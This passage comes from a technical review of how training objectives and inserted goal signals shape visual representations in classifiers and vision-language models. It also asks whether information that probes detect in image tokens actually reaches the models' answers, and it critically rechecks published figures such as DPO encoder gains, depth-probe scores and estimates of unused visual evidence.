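Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $y^c$ and $y^r$ are the preferred and rejected answers to question $q$ about image $I$, $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The paper calls this reinforcement learning, but DPO learns from a fixed set of ranked answers, so the paper's result may not carry over to methods that reward a model for answers it produces itself.

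DPO and supervised fine-tuning used the same 20,000 images and questions, and both updated the whole model. With a linear classifier on top, the encoders trained by DPO recognised ImageNet classes more accurately, by 1.83 percentage points for one encoder and 1.96 for another. The language model attached during training had a larger effect, as an encoder trained by DPO alongside a 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.4 points higher than one trained alongside a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

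These experiments show that an objective defined entirely on text can alter an encoder's output. The reason is less clear, because DPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in more than its objective. It also has more information to learn from, since it receives two answers for every image instead of one. Song, Yun and colleagues write that such training "fundamentally reshapes" the visual representations, which is a strong claim to base on a gap of about two points.

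The gain is also consistent with the SigLIP comparison, because DPO could produce a better encoder than supervised fine-tuning even if both lose some of the original encoder's ability to locate objects.

### Training for robot actions

Robot training changes the task much more drastically. A vision-language-action model is a VLM that developers have trained further to output movements. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, examined one such model, MolmoAct2-LIBERO, and the VLM it started from, Molmo2-ER. At each of the language model's 36 layers, they trained a probe to estimate depth from the image tokens, using a separate depth-estimation model to supply the right answers. Both models received the same camera frames from LIBERO, the robot dataset used in the last stage of training. The score is the share of pixels where the estimated depth is within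 a factor of 1.25 of the target:

| Layers | Before action training | After action training |
|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | 0.705 | 0.617 |
| 9–27 | 0.701 | 0.606 |
| 28–35 | 0.744 | 0.578 |
| 35 alone | 0.752 | 0.506 |

The robot model scored lower at every layer. The drop was largest at the end of the network, but it was already about 0.09 in the first nine layers. This is the best layer-by-layer evidence for the third view. It is also odd, since one would expect a robot arm to need depth information. The model may encode the depth information it needs in a form that the probe reads less well, or it may need little of it in familiar scenes.

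To locate the late drop, Hackett and colleagues removed the output of the feed-forward part of three layers at a time. This part processes each token separately, after attention has mixed information between tokens. Removing it from the last three layers raised the final score from 0.506 to 0.584, while removing attention there raised it only to 0.537. In the original VLM, the same feed-forward edit added just 0.015. They conclude that late feed-forward processing interferes with depth in the robot model. The edit recovers well over half of the drop across the last eight layers, but only about a third of the final gap between the two models, and the probe was trained only once for each condition.

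The change in the last layer is also a problem for the view that every layer has a purpose. Other tokens and the robot's action module use keys and values, which each layer computes from its input. Nothing later uses the last layer's output at the image tokens, so that output cannot affect an action. But the same feed-forward weights also process the text tokens, and training the weights for text would change the output at the image tokens too. Training can evidently change a layer's visual activity without the change serving any goal.

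Other work on robot models also finds losses. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that ordinary action training left attention maps diffuse and noisy, while a version trained to preserve its visual representations still focused on the relevant objects. The focus was clearest in the middle layers. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes models that largely lose their original vision-language abilities during action training. Developers can prevent this by freezing the VLM and training only a small action module, but then the VLM's representations cannot adapt to the robot's task.

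*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) shows how much adaptation robot control needs. A simple action module could not produce effective actions from frozen VLM features, even after the VLM had been trained on questions about physical tasks. A more powerful module did better, but its performance was still limited. Features that work well for captions and questions are evidently not in a convenient form for moving an arm.

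### Where the views conflict

Kornblith and colleagues found that changing a classifier's loss had a consistent effect only in the last third of its layers, whereas the two-task networks differed from layer 2 and the robot model from layer 0. Differences in what each study varied explain most of this disagreement. Switching among nine losses for the same object labels may well leave the early layers unchanged, whereas switching from naming objects to reading text changes them. The studies also used different measures. The contribution measure, unlike CKA, shows which units the rest of the network relies on for each task.

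The robot result still conflicts with the general claim that objectives matter only near the output, but this evidence has two limitations. Action training changed the data as well as the objective, and its last stage used only robot data. The probes also covered only the language model, so the early loss could have come from changes in the vision encoder that supplies its image tokens.

To decide the matter, researchers could train one architecture from scratch on one set of images, with separate networks to name objects, estimate distances, read text and predict a robot's next movement. Each task would need several loss functions and several random starting points. At every layer, they could then compute

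$$\Delta_l=\overline{\text{CKA}}_l(\text{same task and loss})-\overline{\text{CKA}}_l(\text{different tasks})$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of networks with different starting points, using the debiased version of CKA. If early layers are general, $\Delta_l$ should stay near zero until late in the network. If the task shapes every layer, it should be clearly positive from the start, and larger than the gap that comes from changing the loss within a task.

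CKA can miss a small difference that matters, so the experiment would also need a transfer test like the one by Yosinski and colleagues. The researchers would freeze the first few layers of the object-naming network, train new layers above them to estimate distances, and compare the result with a network whose frozen layers were originally trained to estimate distances. If the object-naming network did worse with only one or two layers frozen, that would mean training it to name objects had left even its earliest layers without something needed to estimate distances.

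## How the effect of a goal depends on the layer where it is applied

Researchers can test how much depth matters by inserting the same goal signal at different layers of one network and measuring how well the network then detects a target. Most of these experiments use image classifiers that take no text. The goal is a category or a place, and the researchers deliver it by turning some units up and others down. To make the network look for a knife on the kitchen shelf, for example, they would strengthen the units that respond to knives.

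### Strengthening the units that prefer the target

In *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, Lindsay and Miller (2018) used VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 13 convolutional layers. They replaced its last layer with 20 yes-or-no classifiers, each for one category, such as toaster, bathtub or artichoke, and trained these on ordinary photographs. They then tested the classifiers on harder pictures, some of which overlaid two photographs from different categories, while others arranged four photographs in a grid. With no goal signal, the classifiers were right 64.4 percent of the time on the overlaid pictures and 55.6 percent on the grids, where guessing gives 50 percent.

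The goal signal came from a theory of attention in the brain, which holds that attention strengthens a neuron in proportion to how much it prefers the attended feature, and weakens neurons that prefer something else. For feature map $k$ in layer $l$, the preference for category $c$ is

$$f_c^{lk}=\frac{\bar r_c^{lk}-\bar r^{lk}}{\sigma^{lk}}$$

where $\bar r_c^{lk}$ is the map's average response to pictures of the category, $\bar r^{lk}$ is its average response to all pictures, and $\sigma^{lk}$ is the standard deviation of its responses. When the network looks for category $c$, the activity of the unit at position $i,j$ becomes

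$$x_{ij}^{lk}=(1+\beta f_c^{lk})\,[I_{ij}^{lk}]_+$$

Here $I_{ij}^{lk}$ is the unit's input from the layer below, $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the signal. At $\beta=0.5$, a map with a preference of 0.4 responds 20 percent more strongly than usual, and one with a preference of −0.4 responds 20 percent less strongly.

Lindsay and Miller applied the signal to one layer at a time. The improvement grew with depth and was largest at the last convolutional layer, where accuracy rose by 18.8 percentage points on the overlaid pictures and 22.8 on the grids. Applying the signal to all 13 layers at once worked no better than applying it to one.

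These are best-case figures. For each layer and category, the researchers tried a range of strengths starting at zero and reported the result for the one that gave the highest accuracy. A strength of zero leaves the network unchanged, so no reported effect could be negative. This probably inflates the results for the early layers most, so the selection is unlikely to explain why the effect grows with depth.

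The pattern was similar when the network had to detect stripes at a given angle. The improvement reached 14.4 points when the goal was applied at layer 10, although the units with the sharpest preferences for angle were in the middle layers. Sharper preferences alone therefore can't explain why applying the goal at later layers helped more.

### Why a category signal fades after an early layer

A feature map can respond strongly to a target without the network using it to detect that target. An early map might respond to knives because it responds to any long bright edge, while later layers use such edges mainly to detect railings. Lindsay and Miller therefore measured each map's preference, or how strongly it responds to a category, separately from its gradient, which shows how its activity should change to move the classifier towards the right answer. The correlation between preferences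 and gradients was only about 0.2 in the first layers and rose to about 0.5 in the last. Even in the last four convolutional layers, some maps with a strong preference for a category had negative gradients, so strengthening them made the network less likely to report that category.

A first-order approximation shows why this matters. Let $s$ be the classifier's score for the target, $x_k$ the activity of map $k$, and $g_k=\partial s/\partial x_k$ its gradient. Scaling each map by $1+\beta f_k$ changes its activity by $\beta f_k x_k$, so for a weak signal

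$$\Delta s\approx\beta\sum_k f_k\,g_k\,x_k$$

Because the activities $x_k$ are never negative, a map raises the score if its preference and gradient have the same sign, and lowers it if they have opposite signs. When preferences and gradients are only weakly correlated, much of the sum cancels. If the signal follows the gradients instead, the sum becomes $\beta\sum_k g_k^2x_k$, which can't be negative.

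The experiments fit this account. A signal based on gradients improved accuracy significantly more than one based on preferences at layers 5 to 8 on the overlaid pictures and at layers 5 to 9 on the grids. At the last layers, where preferences and gradients agree best, the two signals did equally well.

Lindsay and Miller also applied each signal at one layer and recorded the activity of later ones. When they strengthened the units that preferred a certain angle, the effect faded over the following layers, because those units do not necessarily activate later units with the same preference. A signal at one layer could even work against the same signal at a later layer, which explains why applying it at all 13 layers at once didn't help. By contrast, the gradient signal bore little resemblance to the units' preferences where it was applied, but by the last layer it had strengthened the units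 that preferred the target.

So the weak results at early layers are partly due to the signal, but they may also depend on the task. When the network had to name the colour of the stripes at a given angle, preferences for angle agreed best with the gradients in the lower layers, the reverse of the pattern for detection.

### A signal for a place

A goal can also specify where to look. Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023), in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, tested such a goal in CORnet-Z, a network of four convolutional layers modelled on the primate visual system. The network's task was to detect whether a grid of four photographs contained a target category. The researchers brightened the quarter of the grid that could hold the target, multiplying its input by up to four before it reached the first layer.

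The network's median AUC over 20 categories rose from 0.71 to 0.80. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random picture with the target a higher score than a random picture without it. Unlike a category signal, this signal passed through all four layers at nearly its original strength.

The difference follows from how convolutional networks work. Their layers keep the spatial layout of the picture, so the top left of one layer mostly feeds the top left of the next. If a signal multiplies everything in a region by the same positive number $a$, then, leaving aside any constant offsets,

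$$[W*(aX)]_+=a\,[W*X]_+$$

where $W$ stands for the filters and $*$ for convolution. The factor comes out the other side unchanged. A category signal multiplies each feature map by a different number, and the next layer mixes the maps together, so no common factor survives.

To test whether the early entry point mattered, Fox and colleagues measured how much the signal had strengthened each region of the network's output and applied that pattern directly to the output of an unmodified network. AUC reached 0.79, almost the same as with the early signal. Dividing the pattern out of the modified network's output returned AUC to 0.72. For this kind of goal, it made hardly any difference whether the goal was applied before the first layer or after the last. The signal also added nothing when the classifier already used only the relevant quarter, which suggests that it helped by excluding the other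 three photographs.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A higher rate of correct detections may mean that a network distinguishes targets better, or only that it says "yes" more often. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities. The hit rate $H$ is the share of pictures with the target in which the detector reports it. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of pictures without the target in which the detector reports it anyway. Sensitivity and criterion are

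$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A larger $d'$ means that the detector separates the two kinds of picture better. A larger $c$ means that it demands more evidence before it reports a target.

Suppose a network looks for knives in 100 pictures with a knife and 100 without. With no particular goal it reports 70 of the knives and raises 10 false alarms. After someone sets it to look for knives, it reports 85 and raises 25 false alarms. The first two rows of the table show what has changed:

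| Invented detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 80.0 |
| Looking for knives | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.71 | −0.18 | 80.0 |
| Very cautious | 0.30 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 1.43 | 64.5 |
| The cautious one with a neutral criterion | 0.816 | 0.184 | 1.80 | 0 | 81.6 |

With the goal applied, the network finds 15 more knives but is slightly worse at telling the two kinds of picture apart. It has lowered its criterion for reporting a knife, and accuracy stays at 80 percent because the extra false alarms offset the extra hits.

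Accuracy does not always reveal such a shift. The last two rows describe a detector that starts out too cautious. Moving its criterion to the neutral point raises accuracy by 17 points without changing sensitivity. This is relevant to the large improvements in VGG-16, because its classifiers also missed targets more often than they raised false alarms.

To test whether the goal signal merely acted like a lower threshold, Lindsay and Miller changed the classifiers' thresholds without the signal. A moderate signal at layer 13 gave a better balance of hits and false alarms than any threshold change did, so a lower threshold can't account for the whole improvement. With stronger signals, false alarms rose steeply and accuracy eventually fell.

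In another test, the network had to decide whether stripes at a given angle appeared in a given quarter of the picture. A signal for the angle lowered the criterion more than a signal for the place, which raised sensitivity more. This was true at both layer 4 and layer 13. So whether the goal improved discrimination or mainly encouraged a "yes" depended more on what the signal specified than on how deep it entered.

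### The cost of looking for one thing

Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had the network learn its goal signal. They inserted a layer of 512 weights, one for each feature map, after the fourth of VGG-16's five convolutional blocks. Every weight started at 1 and could rise or fall, but not below zero. The rest of the network stayed frozen and still chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

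An intensity $\alpha$ determined how much the target class counted during training. If CE is the usual classification loss for a picture, its contribution was

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\text{CE}&\text{if the picture shows the target}\\[2pt]\dfrac{1-\alpha}{999}\,\text{CE}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At $\alpha=0.001$ all classes count equally, so there is no particular goal. At $\alpha=0.5$ the target counts as much as the other 999 classes together. At $\alpha=1$ only the target counts, so training does not penalize the network for reporting it in every picture. The researchers trained a separate set of weights for each of 200 targets at each of five intensities, 1,000 sets in all. They scored a hit when the target was among the network's top five guesses for a picture that contained it, and a false alarm when it was among the top five for a picture that did not.

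As intensity increased, hits and false alarms both rose, and the criterion fell throughout. On ordinary photographs and on blends of two photographs, $d'$ was highest at an intensity of 0.5. On natural adversarial images, which are unedited photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, it was highest at 0.999. The best intensity varies with the type of picture, but it is known only roughly because only five settings were tested, with none between 0.002 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.999.

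Luo and colleagues also tried the network on a photograph from a 1965 issue of *Life* magazine. Many people can see no object in it until they hear that it contains a Dalmatian. With no goal, the network's best guess was "shower curtain", at 5 percent. With the weights for Dalmatians in place, it was "dalmatian", at 55 percent.

The answer in this example is right, but weights that favour Dalmatians will also favour them in pictures without one. A single photograph can't show how often this happens. Measuring that would require trying the same weights on equally confusing photographs with no dog in them. The researchers call such demonstrations anecdotal, and their larger experiments support this caution, because the signals that produced more hits also produced more false alarms. Leading questions put to VLMs raise the same problem.

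The comparison most relevant to depth was with retraining the last layer, a common way to adapt a network. Retraining that layer's 4,096,000 weights with the same loss at $\alpha=0.5$ gave a lower $d'$ than training the 512 weights. Luo and colleagues suggest that the last layer is too late to reshape the representation for the goal, whereas a change in the middle can affect every later layer. The comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the two methods also differ in the number of weights and in what those weights do. Inserting the 512 weights after each block in turn would have been a better test.

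This is consistent with the finding that later is better, because the fourth block of VGG-16 ends at its tenth convolutional layer, and Lindsay and Miller's signals worked best at layers 9 to 13. In both studies, the best point was late in the visual processing but before the final decision. Conditional batch normalisation gave similar results, with most of the benefit coming from the encoder's last two stages.

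### When a network can't keep everything

Applying a goal at a late layer works only if the information the goal needs is still present there. In a small network with many tasks, early layers may have to discard some of that information. Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues (2019), in *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks*, tested when this makes it worthwhile to apply the goal at an early layer.

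The network had a single hidden layer of 32, 64 or 128 units between the image and a yes-or-no answer. Each task was to detect one object, either one of the ten handwritten digits or a scrambled version made by rearranging the pixels in a fixed way. Including the scrambled digits, there were 100, 250 or 500 tasks. A cue specified which object to look for by adjusting the strength of units and adding offsets. In one version the cue acted only between the hidden layer and the answer, and in the other it also acted between the image and the hidden layer.

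With only the late cue, the hidden units must compute the same 32 numbers whatever the task, so those numbers have to work for all 500 objects. The early cue lets the units compute different numbers for different objects. As expected, it helped more as the hidden layer shrank and as the number of tasks grew. But the late cue alone still worked surprisingly well, and even the smallest network reached 87 percent accuracy on 500 tasks.

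The same reasoning may partly explain why InstructBLIP performs better when its connector receives the instruction, because the connector passes only a fixed number of vectors to the language model.

The experiment also shows that removing part of a trained network can overstate how much the task requires that part. Switching off the cue's scaling of unit strength lowered accuracy by 43.0 percentage points, while switching off the offsets lowered it by only 3.9. Yet a network trained from the start with offsets alone reached 90.9 percent on 250 tasks, against 94.7 percent with both. The similar imbalance between scales and shifts in FiLM may also overstate how much scaling matters there.

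Small networks benefited less from a cue in a study of clothing pictures by Thorat, van Gerven and Peelen (2019), *The functional role of cue-driven feature-based feedback in object recognition*. They first trained a network to recognise items such as shoes, then froze it and trained a cue to adjust its hidden layer. The range of pictures in the first stage mattered most. With 3,072 hidden units, a network first trained only on clear pictures of single items gained 15.5 points (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) from the cue when a picture held four items, and 21.4 points when the picture was very blurred. A network first trained on crowded and blurred pictures gained only 2.3 points in each case.

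The two studies probably disagree about small networks because they introduced the cue differently. The digit networks learned their features and their responses to the cue together, so a small hidden layer could develop features that worked well once the cue adjusted them. In the clothing study, the features were already fixed when the cue was introduced, and with only eight hidden units, the cue had little to select from. A larger network can hold more of the features that different goals need, but its training still determines which features it can hold.

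### Signals that travel back to the first layer

In the brain, signals also travel back from later visual areas to earlier ones. Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, built this into a network that processes its input several times. One pathway extracts features from the image, layer by layer. A second pathway runs back down, combines those features with the task, and produces an attention map for each layer. On the next pass, these maps multiply the features:

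$$X_t^{l+1}=\text{Conv}\big(a(Z_{t-1}^{l})\odot X_t^{l}\big)$$

Here $X_t^l$ is the feature activity at layer $l$ on pass $t$, $Z_{t-1}^l$ is the attention map from the previous pass, $a$ is a learned rescaling and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The formula leaves out the network's normalisation steps. On the first pass the maps are flat, so the features can't depend on the task. From the second pass on, a goal that entered at the top can affect every layer that has an attention map, including the first. Whether a goal can affect a layer's features therefore depends on the pass as well as the layer's depth.

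The signal reaches the first layer. In one task, the network saw a short visual cue and then two curves, and had to follow the curve the cue had marked. First-layer units responded more strongly to a curve when it was the target than when it was the distractor. The median index of this difference was 0.43, compared with 0.27 for neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex in a similar task.

The cue also affected what the network reported. When the network judged which of two striped patches had the higher contrast, it was more likely to choose a cued patch. An uncued patch needed a contrast of 0.10 to match a standard of 0.10, but a cued patch needed only 0.09. A cue to the wrong place made a patch's rotation harder to detect. The network detected the rotation half the time at 8.2 degrees with a correct cue, 8.8 degrees with a neutral cue, and 10.1 degrees with a misplaced one.

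These results show that a goal can act at the first layer of a network that has learned to use it there, but not that the first layer is the best place, because the attention maps work on several layers together. Salehi and colleagues also trained the features and the feedback together, whereas VGG-16 had learned its features before anyone inserted a goal. FiLM's networks had also learned to use the signal, and one entry point at the first block worked nearly as well as four. Such training allows later layers to adapt to a goal applied early.

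### Inserted signals and ordinary requests

The best layer for applying a goal depends on the kind of goal and on whether the network was trained to use it. A category signal works best in late layers when it is added to an already trained classifier, while a location signal works about equally well in early or late layers. Joint training can make early signals useful, especially when the network has limited capacity. The strongest evidence for applying goals late therefore covers only category signals in networks that were not trained to use them.

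In all the experiments on finished classifiers, the researchers also chose the layer, the form of the signal and its strength. The signal that worked best in VGG-16's later layers changed activity by about 28.5 percent on average, and the place signal in CORnet-Z multiplied part of its input by four. Like other interventions, these experiments show what a goal could do at a given layer, but they don't show what a prompt such as "List the hazards" does in a VLM.

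*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined Qwen and Gemma models while they either searched a picture for a target or viewed it freely. It used the attention weights in the models' decoder layers to map important regions, and compared these maps with maps from people doing the same two tasks. How well the maps matched depended strongly on the combination of the model's goal and the person's goal. Because no signal had been inserted, the models' own processing must have directed attention according to the task. But attention weights show only how much tokens draw on different parts of a picture. They don't show whether a model that searches for a knife becomes better at telling knives from other things, or only more likely to report one.

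## Whether information found by a probe reaches the report

Suppose a model describes a kitchen shelf without mentioning the knife on it, but a probe can easily detect the knife from the model's image tokens. The probe's success doesn't show that the model recognized the knife and left it out, because the probe may have learned to recognize knives during its own training. Even if the network does represent the knife, the probe's score doesn't show that the language model can use that representation in an answer.

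### Why a probe can score too well

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn things that the network never represented. For example, a probe trained to separate dangerous objects from harmless ones, using photographs of knives, bleach, cups and tins, could learn only which kinds of object belong in which group. Testing it on new photographs of the same kinds of object would not reveal this.

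*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* describes a method that can expose this problem. Hewitt and Liang worked with text and gave each word a random label that it kept wherever it occurred. For the shelf, we could toss a coin for each kind of object and train the probe to predict the result. If the probe scores 95 percent on danger and 90 percent on the coin tosses, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is only 5 points, and the 95 percent is little evidence that the network represents danger. If it scored 60 percent on the coin tosses, the 95 percent would be much stronger evidence.

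Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) encountered a cruder version of the problem in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*. They drew diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows and trained probes to read facts such as the colour of node A from a VLM. All the diagrams in a test set had the same layout, so a probe applied at node A's position could always be right by outputting the colour there, without identifying which node was A. The researchers solved this by adding training diagrams without a node A, for which the correct output was "absent".

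Picking the best layer or image position after seeing all the scores also inflates the reported score. On a two-way question with 200 test images, guessing scores 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of 100 independent guessers would score about 59 percent. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers and positions give similar results. To remove it, researchers have to choose the layer and position on one set of images and score them on another.

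None of these precautions shows that the network uses what the probe reads. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, probes could read the shape of a node in the diagrams from the image tokens about equally well throughout the language model. Yoshida and colleagues replaced the tokens from which the probe read the shape correctly with an average vector and, as a control, replaced the same number of random tokens. At the first layer, accuracy on questions about shape fell by 52.0 points more than in the control. The difference was 10.4 points at layer 18 and zero at layer 35, the last layer whose image tokens can affect the answer. By layer 35, the model no longer needed the shape from those tokens, although probes could still read it there.

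### Visual evidence behind wrong answers

*Encoded but Unused* measures how often a VLM answers incorrectly even though its image tokens contain the right answer. Veikherman and colleagues used 6,074 photographs averaging more than 17 objects each. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of a named object, and listed the possible answers in the prompt.

Their probe, VELens, uses the logit lens to rank every word in the vocabulary for each image token. If the object is a yellow car, the score of image token $k$ at layer $l$ is the share of competing colour words that rank below "yellow":

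$$s_l(k)=\frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u\in T^-}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{rank}_l(k,u)>\text{rank}_l(k,\text{yellow})\big]$$

Here $T^-$ is the set of words for the other colours, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the tokens inside a box around the car gives one number per layer, and a small classifier turns those numbers into a yes or no. A second probe checks whether the network has located the car. The most accurate version measured how strongly the word "car" in the question attended to the box. Evidence counts as present only if both probes succeed. The best pair of probes reached an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

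This design reduces two of the problems described above. The colour classifier receives one number per layer instead of thousands per token, so it can memorise little. It also combines all the layers, so the researchers didn't have to pick the best one, and they chose its other settings using images outside the test set.

The probe still makes mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues put bounds on the share of errors in which the evidence was present, $\mu$. Let $D$ be the share of errors in which the probe detects the right answer. Let $D_-$ be that share after adding noise to the object, and $D_+$ the share after blurring everything else. Then

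$$1-\frac{1-D}{1-D_-}\;\le\;\mu\;\le\;\frac{D}{D_+}$$

The lower bound assumes that the probe detects nothing at least as often when evidence is missing as it does for the noisy pictures. Evidence is missing in a share $1-\mu$ of the errors, so under this assumption the probe detects nothing in at least $(1-\mu)(1-D_-)$ of all errors. The total share where it detects nothing is $1-D$, so $(1-\mu)(1-D_-) \le 1-D$, and rearranging gives the bound. The upper bound follows from the matching assumption about the blurred pictures.

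| Share of errors (%) | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence present but unused, estimate | 84.4 | 70.0 |
| Evidence present but unused, lower bound | 77.5 | 61.0 |
| Evidence missing, estimate | 15.6 | 30.0 |
| Evidence missing, upper bound | 22.5 | 39.0 |

The paper also reports 86.5 percent for LLaVA on unedited pictures in the noise experiment and doesn't explain why this differs from 84.4 percent. Blurring the background raised detection only to 88.8 percent. That puts the upper bound on unused evidence at about 97 percent, which rules out very little.

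The lower bounds depend heavily on the assumption behind them. Suppose the probe never misses evidence that is present, but reports evidence in a fraction $f$ of the errors where it is missing. Then $D=\mu+f(1-\mu)$, so

$$\mu=\frac{D-f}{1-f}$$

The published lower bounds correspond to an $f$ of about 31 percent for LLaVA and 23 percent for Qwen. If $f$ were 50 percent, unused evidence would still account for 69 percent of LLaVA's errors, but only 40 percent of Qwen's. The finding that unused evidence is the main problem is therefore much more secure for LLaVA than for Qwen.

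The way the researchers merged the dataset's labels may have caused false alarms. To keep the answer lists short, they changed "octagonal" to "triangular" and "off white" to "gray". A model that calls an off-white wall "white" is then counted as wrong. The probe was trained on the merged labels, so it could have learned to detect "gray" in the same wall. Some of the apparently unused evidence may therefore come from labeling rules that only the probe had a chance to learn. The paper doesn't report how many errors involve such labels, or how often the probe would have accepted both the model's wrong answer and the right one.

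The probe also has an advantage over the model, because the researchers give it the object's location. In a final experiment, they gave the model similar help by multiplying the weight of the text tokens' attention to the object's box by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of the others. It also made 4.74 percent of the correct answers wrong. The difference between 25.2 and 12 percent is good evidence that the probe detects something the model can use. But about three-quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so more attention to the right place was usually not enough. Strengthening attention to some other region would have been a useful control.

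### Arrows in diagrams and dots in scatter plots

Yoshida and colleagues claim a similar gap in the title of their diagram study. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly named the colour of a node 95.5 percent of the time and identified whether an edge joined two nodes 81.2 percent of the time. It scored 53.9 percent on which way an arrow pointed and 55.9 percent on whether a path led from one node to another through a third, where guessing would score 50 percent. Yoshida and colleagues report that probes could nevertheless read both the arrow's direction and the path's existence from the network.

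The evidence for these two facts is thin. The researchers counted any probe accuracy above chance as a success, and the model's own answers were above chance too. Their score for each layer is the highest accuracy at any position in the image, and each test set for a two-way question had 200 diagrams, so the inflation described earlier applies. An appendix to the paper lists arrow direction and paths among the facts that linear probes capture poorly.

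The interventions can't support the claim, because replacing tokens can't lower an accuracy that is already at chance. They had large effects on answers about facts such as node shape and edge colour, which the model usually reported correctly. These effects confirm that the probes found useful signals for those facts, but they don't show a gap between what the probes found and what the model reported.

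In the flowchart tests, the model's accuracy was exactly 50.0 percent on both arrow direction and paths. A model that always gave the same answer would get that result, even if its score for "forward" relative to "backward" shifted with the arrow. One could check this by comparing these scores across diagrams, without training a probe.

Scatter plots provide stronger evidence. In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked three VLMs for the coordinates of coloured shapes on an 8 by 8 grid. As the number of shapes increased, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy at listing coordinates fell from 91 to 20 percent, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from a peak of 60 to 20 percent. Yet linear probes on the vision encoders gave the right coordinates every time. The test plots used combinations of coordinates absent from the probes'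 training, so the probes could not have memorised the positions.

These probes also had an advantage over the model. The researchers trained a separate probe for each of the 16 combinations of shape and colour, so the probe for red squares never had to identify which dot a question referred to, whereas the model has to do this for every question.

The probes also scored lower inside the language models than in the vision encoders. In LLaVA-OneVision, their accuracy dropped sharply and did not recover. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore place the main problem in the hand-off between the encoder and the language model. If they are right, the network contained the coordinates, but not in a convenient form at the point where it produces the answer. This differs from a failure in which the language model ignores image tokens that clearly encode the answer. Probing only the encoder can't distinguish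 these two failures.

To check the later steps, they wrote the true coordinates into the start of the model's reasoning. Accuracy on basic tasks, such as finding the distance between two dots, improved substantially for LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, so these models could do much of the arithmetic once they had the numbers. But on tasks that involve all the dots together, such as judging a correlation, adding the coordinates made all three models perform worse.

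*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) also locates the problem after the encoder. According to Veikherman and colleagues, it shows that information easily recovered from the encoder's intermediate layers may not affect the answer. According to Liu and colleagues, it also claims that VLMs underuse what their encoders capture and rely instead on expectations from language. A VLM describing the kitchen shelf would then list what kitchens usually contain, even when its encoder has represented the knife.

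### Image tokens that do better than the model

Liu and colleagues compared a VLM's answers with answers computed from its stored image tokens. They did this without training a probe, which avoided the risk that the probe had learned the task. In the art-style test, the model had to choose which of two pictures shared the style of a reference picture. To get an answer from the image tokens, the researchers averaged each picture's value vectors and chose the option whose average was closer to the reference picture's. They used the same method to test visual similarity. In the third task, the model had to match a point on an object in one photograph to one of several points in another, while the researchers used the image tokens to find the nearest match anywhere in the second photograph.

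| Share of all items (%) | Art style | Visual similarity | Matching points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 53.8 | 79.3 | 36.0 |
| Only the image tokens right | 33.3 | 18.5 | 7.5 |
| Only the model right | 6.0 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| Neither right | 12.9 | 2.2 | 56.5 |

On art style, the model was wrong on 46.2 percent of the items, and the image tokens gave the right answer for 33.3 of those 46.2 points. That looks as if 72 percent of the errors came from unused information. But with two options, guessing would have got half of them right, or 23.1 points. Suppose the tokens identify the right answer for a share $k$ of all items, counting only those the model got wrong, and guess on the rest of its errors. Then

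$$k+\frac{46.2-k}{2}=33.3,\qquad k=20.4$$

On this estimate, unused information explains about 44 percent of the errors. The same correction for visual similarity gives 16.3 of 20.7 points, or 79 percent, because the image tokens were right on nearly all of the model's errors. The correction doesn't apply to the matching task, where a guess anywhere in the photograph would rarely be right, and where the image tokens were right on few of the model's errors.

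The correction is rough because it assumes that each answer read from the tokens is either certain or a guess. Comparing total accuracy is safer, because lucky guesses raise both scores. On art style, answers read from the image tokens were right 81.1 percent of the time and the model's own answers 53.8 percent, a gap of 27.3 points. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy would have risen by 33.3 points if the model had reported what its tokens contain. To gain that much, the model would also have had to keep its own answer in the 6 percent of cases where only that answer was right.

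Choosing the best layer afterwards may also have inflated the result. Liu and colleagues don't say how they chose the head and layer for the paired tasks, and they mention no separate images for making that choice in their other tests. If they chose from all 112 sets of values in LLaVA-OneVision using the same 234 art-style items, the score is somewhat too high, but selection could hardly explain all of it. Of the roughly 108 items the model got wrong, the image tokens gave the right answer on about 78, while the best of 112 independent guessers would be right on about 67.

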